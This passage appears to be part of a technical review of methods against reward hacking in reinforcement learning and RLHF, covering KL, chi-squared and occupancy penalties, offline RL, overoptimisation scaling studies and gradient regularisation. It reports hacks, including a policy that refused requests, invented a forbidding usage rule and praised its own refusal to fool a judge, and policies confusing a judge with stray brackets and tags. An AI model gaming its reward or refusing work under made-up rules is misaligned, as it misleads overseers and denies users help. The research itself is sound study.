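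A supervised loss pulls the policy towards common responses in the data, but this method treats all supported tokens alike, however rare. The policy can therefore move far from the reference model without a penalty as long as every token has support. The safety of such moves depends on how well support predicts the reward model's accuracy. In a test on responses generated during training, the proxy reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

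Support is evidently informative, but the reward model still got about a quarter of the supported pairs wrong, and the method doesn't address those errors. A language model also gives almost every token some positive probability, so a practical version needs a cutoff. The proof doesn't determine where to put it. Padding an answer with familiar phrases could pass any reasonable cutoff, because each token would be plausible given the text before it.

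## Experiments in simulated environments where the true reward is known

In a simulator, researchers can write down both a proxy reward and a true reward, train the policy on the proxy, and use the true reward only to measure the result. They don't need human judges or a gold reward, and they can see exactly how far the true reward falls. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared several penalties this way in *Correlated Proxies*. They didn't test a supervised loss, but their best penalties need only samples of trusted behaviour, not its probabilities, so they are partly data-based.

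### A proxy that stops tracking the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, the trusted behaviour that developers start from. For a language model, this is the reference model. A proxy reward is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

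The correlation requirement excludes absurd cases, such as training on the negative of the true reward. The threshold separates hacking from mediocre results. This definition is narrower than the one used so far, since a policy that produces some hacks but improves on average doesn't count as reward hacking.

In the three-output example, suppose the good output, the ordinary one and the hack have true rewards of 1, 0 and −5 and keep their proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 5. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.79 under the reference model, because the hack appears only once in a thousand outputs. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy raises the mean true reward from 0.30 to 0.36. At $\beta = 1$, the mean true reward drops to 0.04, which counts as hacking, and the correlation over the new policy's outputs is −0.80.

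### Occupancy measures and a lower bound

A driving or medical policy acts many times, and each action affects the situations, or states, that follow. Its occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

A policy's mean reward is the average of the reward over this distribution. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy in mean true reward and mean proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

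$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's, without the factor of one half used earlier. After rescaling, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. As in the previous section, the chi-squared divergence limits how much a new policy can inflate the mean of that part. Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy.

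In the three-output example, this gives $\lambda \approx 0.30$. The optimal policy produces the good output 97% of the time and the hack 2.6% of the time, for a mean true reward of 0.84. With a KL penalty tuned to reach the same proxy reward, the optimal policy would produce the hack 12% of the time, for a mean true reward of −0.13.

Setting $\lambda$ is difficult because it depends on $r$, which developers have to estimate. A sample of 100 outputs from the reference model has a 90% chance of containing no hack. In such a sample the proxy and true rewards agree perfectly, so the formula sets the penalty to zero. The bound also covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits. For any $r$ below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where better policies exist but the bound never rises above zero, so it can rule out hacking without showing that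 any improvement is possible.

### Small changes in action that add up

The usual KL penalty compares the new policy's action distribution with the base policy's in each state that the new policy visits. In the glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step had similar action distributions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

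A simplified version of one of their proofs shows how this happens. Suppose a system starts in a healthy state, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a harmful one, while another policy has a 2% chance. The KL between their action distributions in the healthy state is only 0.004 nats, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the share of time in the harmful state rises from 50% to 66%. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and $\gamma = 0.999$, the KL is ten times smaller but the shift is about the same.

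According to their theorem, for any penalty of this type, some environment contains a policy that improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy. This is less damning than it sounds, because the proof fixes the penalty first and then chooses an environment where it is too weak. A developer could reduce the harm with a larger coefficient, but experiments are needed to show whether any improvement would then remain.

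### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a large simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates their ratio with a discriminator, a network $d$ that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In each round, ORPO runs both policies in the simulator and trains the discriminator to minimise

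$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big].$$

The best possible discriminator has output $d = \log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})$. ORPO then subtracts a multiple of $e^{d}$ from the proxy reward for a chi-squared penalty, or a multiple of $d$ for a KL penalty, and updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

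Unlike a supervised loss, ORPO's penalty is evaluated on the new policy's behaviour, so it increases as that behaviour becomes less like the base policy's. The examples of the base policy's behaviour could in principle come from a fixed dataset, but ORPO generates new ones each round.

The penalty's accuracy depends on the discriminator, whose errors the exponential magnifies. Training crashed without a cap on the term, so Laidlaw and colleagues added one, but making it ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. In the glucose simulator, the discriminator's output was close to the exact log-ratio.

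### Results in five environments

Four of the environments are realistic and the fifth is a small gridworld.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Short average commute | Average speed of all cars | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic mitigation | Includes the political cost of decisions | Leaves out that cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
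| Glucose monitoring | Patient's health | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
| RLHF | Score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | Score from a 70-million-parameter reward model | A fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter language model |
| Tomato gridworld | Tomatoes watered | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Trained on the true reward, then given 10% random actions |

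In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on it without a penalty caused reward hacking. In the traffic simulator, a car stopped permanently on the motorway's on-ramp. Cars already on the motorway could then travel fast, which raised the average speed, while those on the ramp never arrived.

The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

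| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
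| KL on state–action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalties on action distributions prevented the collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators the policy performed only about as well as before training. Penalising state–action occupancy did better with either divergence in all four environments where the comparison applies. In the glucose simulator, the chi-squared version closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty closed only 21% of that gap.

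The choice between KL and chi-squared had a less consistent effect. Chi-squared did better in six of the eight occupancy comparisons but only two of the five action comparisons.

These are also best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each coefficient. For the chi-squared penalty on state–action occupancy in the glucose simulator, the best coefficient was 0.01. At 0.0025 the true reward was −93.3, and at 0.05 it was −113.3, both well below the base policy's. A developer who knew only the proxy reward could easily have chosen a harmful coefficient.

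All the penalties also depend on having a good base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, consider cases without one. They have people compare the trained policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and learn a correction to the proxy reward from these comparisons. On a suite of reward-hacking benchmarks, their method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlated-proxy definition.

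### The language-model comparison

In the RLHF environment, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine coefficients for each penalty. The median score was above the base policy's at five of them with chi-squared and at two with KL. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' answers with the base policy's. At the best coefficients, the median win rates were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. But the five chi-squared runs all had win rates between 52% and 54%, whereas one KL run hacked the reward and won only 12% of its comparisons.

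The loss terms in the paper's appendix suggest that this experiment actually compared a forward KL with and without a chi-squared penalty, so it gives little evidence about the reverse KL. Let $\rho$ be the new policy's probability for a response divided by the base policy's. The KL runs add a multiple of $\log\rho + 1/\rho - 1$ to the loss. This is the k3 estimator used as a loss, and its average gradient on samples from the new policy is that of a forward KL. The chi-squared runs add a multiple of $\rho + 1/\rho - 2$, whose average gradient on the same samples is that of a forward KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. The hacked run fits the theoretical worry that a forward KL is a weak guard, though it was only one run in five.

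### The same problem in offline control

Researchers in robotics and control had already worked on a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards and can't try anything new. Many offline methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$, where $r$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state in the record.

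The policy's choice $\pi(s')$ may be an action that does not appear in the data for that state. If $Q$ overestimates its value, the data cannot correct the mistake, and the policy learns to prefer the action. The inflated value also enters the targets for earlier states, so the errors compound, as *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes. This resembles reward hacking, with $Q$ as the proxy and the reward actually earned as the true reward.

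Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance to offline learning superficial, because offline learning suffers from missing data while their proxy rewards are wrong by design. The analogy fits a reward model trained on too few comparisons better than it fits a text-recognition score, which more data wouldn't fix.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the problem by adding a supervised loss. Their method, TD3+BC, takes an existing algorithm called TD3 and adds behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to imitate recorded actions. It maximises

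$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\lambda$ is 2.5 divided by the average size of $Q$, so that the balance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

TD3+BC's normalised scores on 15 datasets from three simulated robots added up to 979, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning alone and 975 for Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method that took over three times as long to train. Without the supervised loss, it performed poorly except on some datasets of random actions. Combining reinforcement learning with the supervised loss helped most when the data was of mixed quality. On one such dataset for a walking robot, behaviour cloning scored 12 and TD3+BC scored 101. The data could also limit TD3+BC's performance. When the running robot's recorded actions were random, it scored 10, compared with 32 for Fisher-BRC.

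The same results table gives only 284 for a version of BRAC, which penalises divergence from the policy that collected the data. This large gap may overstate the advantage of the supervised loss, because Fujimoto and Gu took the BRAC scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning the algorithm. Wu, Tucker and Nachum, who developed BRAC, had found in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that its results depended heavily on tuning.

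Wu and colleagues compared four penalties on four simulated robots, searching over learning rates and penalty strengths for each. Two of the penalties were reverse KLs, one computed from an imitation of the data-collecting policy and the other estimated with a discriminator. The other two used different measures of distance, and one of these also used a discriminator. No penalty was consistently better than the others. When the researchers reused another penalty's settings for the KL, the KL wrongly appeared to be worse. The penalties that used a discriminator were more sensitive to tuning, which is also a concern for ORPO.

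They also found that subtracting the penalty inside the value function, so that each action is also penalised for later divergence, usually worked slightly better than penalising only the current action. Laidlaw and colleagues put ORPO's penalty in the reward but describe the action penalty as a loss term, so part of the advantage they report for occupancy penalties may come from this difference. The learned values were a poor guide to which policies performed well, so they couldn't replace the true reward for choosing settings.

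Later work has mostly adjusted this recipe rather than replacing it. *Improving TD3-BC* relaxes the constraint on the policy, *Expert or not?* (2025) still uses the original objective, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline. The textbook attributes part of TD3+BC's success to TD3 training two value functions and using the lower estimate, a simple form of pessimism.

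### Limits of the comparison with generative models

The success of behaviour cloning in TD3+BC depends on the policy choosing a single action in each state. Such a policy can adopt a hack only by moving that action away from the data, and the squared error grows with the distance. If we treat the policy and the data as Gaussians with equal variance, the forward and reverse KL are identical. Generative models don't have this restriction. A language model can imitate the data most of the time and produce a hack in a small share of its outputs, which a forward KL barely penalises. An image generator can do the same by turning some of its starting noise into hacks.

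The advantage of occupancy penalties also mostly disappears for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues show that when a model writes one response to a prompt, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising the distribution of responses. For the KL, this equivalence also holds token by token, because each partial text can arise from only one sequence of tokens.

They expect the two penalties to diverge once language models hold long conversations or use tools, but this depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, the probabilities of users' replies and tool outputs cancel when we divide one policy's occupancy by the other's, so the two KL penalties remain equal. An occupancy penalty would add something only if it compared the outcomes of the model's actions, such as the files on a computer, regardless of how the model reached them.

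## Language-model experiments with the KL penalty

No simulator can compute the true reward of a chat response, so most language-model experiments use a stronger model's scores as the gold reward. Their results on the KL penalty seem to conflict. In some experiments the penalty prevents training from collapsing, while in others it makes no difference or lowers accuracy. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how strong the penalty was, how inaccurate the training reward was, and what the researchers held equal when they compared policies.

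### The gold-reward design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later studies. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against the smaller models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm.

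The gold reward rose at first and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and setting the starting policy's gold reward to zero, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the curves well, except very near the start:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, so a policy has lost all its gains by the time its KL is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, which moves the peak to a higher KL. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward, but its reward peaked at almost the same KL.

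Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

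*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for DPO and related methods, which have the KL penalty built into their loss. These methods train no separate reward model, so the paper uses GPT-4's preferences between the policy's answers and the dataset's as the gold measure. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the over-optimisation.

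### Equal steps, equal KL or equal proxy reward

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depends only on the KL. If this holds, the same penalty can look useful, useless or harmful depending on how the runs are compared.

After the same number of training steps, the penalised policy has a lower KL than the unpenalised one. Its gold reward is therefore higher if the unpenalised policy is far past the gold-reward peak, and lower if neither policy has reached the peak. At equal KL, the two policies have the same gold reward. At equal proxy reward, the penalised policy again has the lower KL, because it gained more proxy reward per unit of KL. Its gold reward is therefore lower before the peak and higher after it.

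Equal KL is also a poor basis for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL before gold reward peaked and then declined. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A policy can move far from the reference model in ways unrelated to the reward, or change its behaviour greatly with a small, well-aimed shift. A supervised loss may well use KL differently from a KL penalty, so either could look better on a plot of gold reward against KL without necessarily being the better guard against reward hacking.

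### Penalty strengths that were probably too weak

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of its scores and used these models as the proxy reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

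Judges that scored responses without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking in every policy. Larger judges delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak in gold reward. The largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, had an agreement coefficient of 0.88 out of 1 with the gold judge on ordinary responses, but it still led to severe hacking.

Liu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against this 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking when scored by the gold judge. They interpret this as agreeing with Gao and colleagues, but the penalty may have been too weak.

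Because GRPO normalises the rewards, $\beta$ is the penalty per nat, measured in standard deviations of the judge's score. At $\beta = 0.1$, the strongest setting, scoring one standard deviation higher than another response offsets being $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely under the reference model. Over a response of 500 tokens, that is only 0.02 nats per token. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same lead offsets a factor of about $10^{43}$, so the penalty hardly restricts the policy. The normalisation also weakens the penalty as hacking progresses, because the standard deviation shrinks once nearly every response scores close to 9.

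These figures describe the optimum under a correct reverse KL gradient. If the training code used the k3 loss that is common in GRPO, the penalty in these runs was closer to a forward KL. In either case, a sweep up to $\beta = 1$ or higher would give better evidence on whether a KL penalty can stop this kind of hacking.

The same study also shows that a policy can raise its gold reward by exploiting the gold judge. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from the gold judge kept rising too. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading over 100 responses from one such policy, which used the same trick throughout. It refused the request, invented a usage rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge continued to give high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also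 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

### Where the penalty helps

The evidence for the KL penalty is strongest when the proxy reward is bad enough to ruin a policy trained without the penalty. In the summarisation experiment by Xu and colleagues, the penalty rescued the policy trained on an ordinary reward model but slightly hurt the one trained on a pessimistic reward model.

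Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same pattern across three kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions using a learned reward model, and to solve school mathematics problems using either a language-model judge or a rule that checks the final answer and its format. The instruction-following figures below are win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1-Nano, and the mathematics figures are the percentage of test problems solved. The last column shows results for the researchers' method, gradient regularisation, which uses no KL penalty.

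| Proxy reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
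| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The clearest case is the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge, a model of the same size that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, and with one it rose to 55.5%. Ackermann and colleagues noticed that unpenalised policies had learned to confuse the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. Since mathematics problems have known answers, this result doesn't depend on a gold reward that might be wrong.

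With the rule as the reward, there was much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about 8 points but the larger one's by only half a point. The smaller policy probably lost more because the penalty kept it close to its starting model, which solved just 3% of the problems.

The instruction-following results also suggest that the penalty does more than early stopping can. Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, based on its win rate on the training prompts, but the unpenalised policies were still 4 to 9 points behind the penalised ones.

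The choice of algorithm may explain the difference. PPO restricts how far each update can move the policy from a recent copy of itself, and Gao and colleagues note that this slows the growth of the KL even without an explicit penalty. This restriction also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not identify. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update on each batch of responses, so their unpenalised runs had no such restriction and adding a KL penalty could make more difference. Their penalised results also came from a search over penalty strengths, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

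### A penalty that preserves the starting model's mistakes

A strong KL penalty can also preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model so small that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The policy was a transformer with 101,706 parameters that solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checking program accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. Accepted answers received a reward of 1, and all others received 0.

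Li and colleagues measured hacking as the share of the probability on accepted answers that falls on the wrong one, averaged over problems. A KL penalty's optimum leaves this share unchanged, because the two accepted answers have the same reward. Training without a penalty can change it, and when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, such training cut the share from about 0.13 to 0.025. Each wrong answer was rewarded on one problem but rejected on the other 63, and because all the problems use the same weights, those rejections made it less likely everywhere.

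Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this benefit. The share of hacks stayed at its starting value, and accuracy was 0.821 instead of 0.978. The reward-tilted formula gives almost the same accuracy when applied to the distribution that the starting model had learned to imitate. Its optimum puts about 82% of the probability on correct answers, 11% on wrong answers that were accepted and 7% on rejected answers. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from hacks that the penalty preserved, and less from a failure to learn which answers earn a reward.

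However, when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, nothing in training made that answer less likely. The share of hacks changed little on average at the learning rate Li and colleagues selected, but rose by 0.60 at three times that rate. A penalty that kept the original odds would have helped there. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty is useful only if the starting model's mix of correct and wrong accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

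This is a tiny model with errors that the researchers planted, so the effect may differ in size in language models. It still helps explain why the published sweeps look so different. At $\beta = 0.3$ with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by at most 28. The strongest penalty that Liu and colleagues tried allows a factor of 22,000 for each standard deviation of reward. Their penalty was probably too weak to prevent hacking, while the one in the multiplication experiment was strong enough to preserve hacking. Comparing the values of $\beta$ alone would miss this difference because the studies measure reward in different units.

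### Resetting the reference model

If staying close to the starting model limits improvement, developers can update the reference model during training. He et al. do this for image generators, and Ackermann et al. tested it on language models by resetting the reference model to the current policy after a fixed number of steps. In theory this should weaken the protection against reward hacking, since $i$ rounds of training with penalty strength $\beta$ have the same optimum as a single run with strength $\beta/i$.

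The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The table gives the percentage of summaries that this model scored above the reference summaries.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
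| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets improved three of the four policies by 8 to 16 points. For the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, no fixed penalty the researchers tried reached the same gold reward, so resets weren't equivalent to lowering $\beta$. How the policy reached its final distribution evidently mattered, and a formula for the optimum doesn't describe that.

In the researchers' explanation, the proxy reward rose quickly after each reset and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, further training made the gradient smaller, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. The next round then started from this policy. Resetting as soon as the reward stalled would skip this further training.

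Resets did not show the same advantage in instruction following. They gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference model. They also need many more training steps. The summarisation result shows that a fixed reference model isn't always the best way to use a KL penalty, but it doesn't show that resets are better in general.

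### Penalising sharp optima

Gradient regularisation aims for the same effect directly. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient,

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the mean proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. Training then favours flat optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp optima are more likely to be hacks. If the true reward changes smoothly with a response's meaning, then two responses with nearly the same meaning should have similar true rewards. A large difference in their proxy rewards must then be an error. Their formal proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so for language models the argument is only suggestive.

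To estimate the penalty's effect, the training program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

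Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every row of the earlier table, by 17 points for the smaller policy with a language-model judge and by 12 for the larger one. It needs neither a reference model nor a dataset, so it would still be a strong competitor to a supervised loss that only beat the KL penalty in these settings.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a hack that lies on a flat optimum, although they saw no such case. A reward model that gives slightly higher scores to longer answers might create such a hack, because the reward would rise gently with length, without the sharp change that the method penalises.

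## Language-model experiments with a supervised loss

Developers have combined supervised losses with reinforcement learning in language models since at least 2022, but rarely to prevent reward hacking. Most of the experiments measure whether the model keeps its earlier abilities or how many problems it solves. A few measure hacking, but most of those use the fixed data in some way other than a supervised loss during reinforcement learning.

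### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI explains that InstructGPT's KL penalty was there to limit over-optimisation, while the supervised loss on pretraining text was there to repair falling benchmark scores. Training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big],$$

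where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the supervised loss. OpenAI called this version PPO-ptx, and the version with $\gamma=0$ simply PPO.

OpenAI also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the supervised loss, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A suitable weight $\gamma$ on the supervised loss reversed the drops in performance on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP, and reduced the proxy reward only slightly. Raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ to as much as 100 times its usual value never fully reversed the drops and greatly reduced the proxy reward. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model for the KL penalty gave similar results.

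The likely reason is that the two terms are computed on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. The policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still get worse at reading comprehension, because it uses the same weights for both. The supervised loss is computed on pretraining text, which covers far more kinds of writing. The result is good evidence that a supervised loss on broad data prevents forgetting better than a KL penalty on narrow prompts, but it is little evidence about which better prevents reward hacking.

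OpenAI's human evaluations are more direct evidence about hacking, and they show no clear benefit from the pretraining term. The term did not change labellers' preferences much, and the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the PPO models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. If the PPO models had been badly over-optimised and the pretraining term had prevented it, labellers should have preferred the PPO-ptx models. But both versions had a KL penalty, which may have left little hacking to prevent.

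### Supervised terms in later models

Later developers have used supervised terms for similar reasons. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes adding a log-likelihood term on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.2, to the DPO loss, in order to keep the model's formatting intact and stop preferred responses from becoming less likely. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes adding a supervised loss on hand-picked examples, also called a PTX loss, during reinforcement learning to keep the model from forgetting good data and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. Neither company presents the term as a defence against a faulty reward model.

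Related work uses a forward KL to preserve variety. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, because the model loses some of its initial approaches. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes DPH-RL, which draws samples from the initial model before training and trains on them during reinforcement learning, using a forward KL or a similar divergence. The paper reports better results on both measures. This fits the theory, since a forward KL keeps some probability on every output in the data. However, the rewards came from checking answers and the paper measured accuracy, so the results don't show whether the method guards against reward hacking.

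### Forgetting under on-policy training

A supervised loss can also cause forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models at similar performance on a new task and found that they forgot less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task.

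Two equally accurate models can be at very different distances from their starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a question correctly in a familiar style 30% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer mostly reinforces the familiar style, because the model samples it more often. Once the model always answers correctly, its reverse KL from the starting point is about 1.2 nats. Supervised training on a dataset written entirely in the unfamiliar style also produces a model that always answers correctly, but its reverse KL is 4.6 nats.

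This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised data to teach something new, while OpenAI used text the model had already learned, so the loss pulled the policy back towards its old abilities. Regularising with human-written answers in an unfamiliar style could therefore increase forgetting even if it reduced reward hacking.

### Preferred responses under RPO

Liu and colleagues tested RPO, which adds a supervised loss on preferred responses to DPO, on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. For one, they started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and trained it on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. For the other, they started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and trained it on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They used the same settings for RPO as for DPO, apart from the supervised loss.

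For each pair of models, GPT-4 compared their answers to 150 held-out prompts. The evaluation also included two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives a win rate against a version of GPT-4, corrected for answer length.

| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the reference model (%) | 77.3 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
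| Wins against the other method (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

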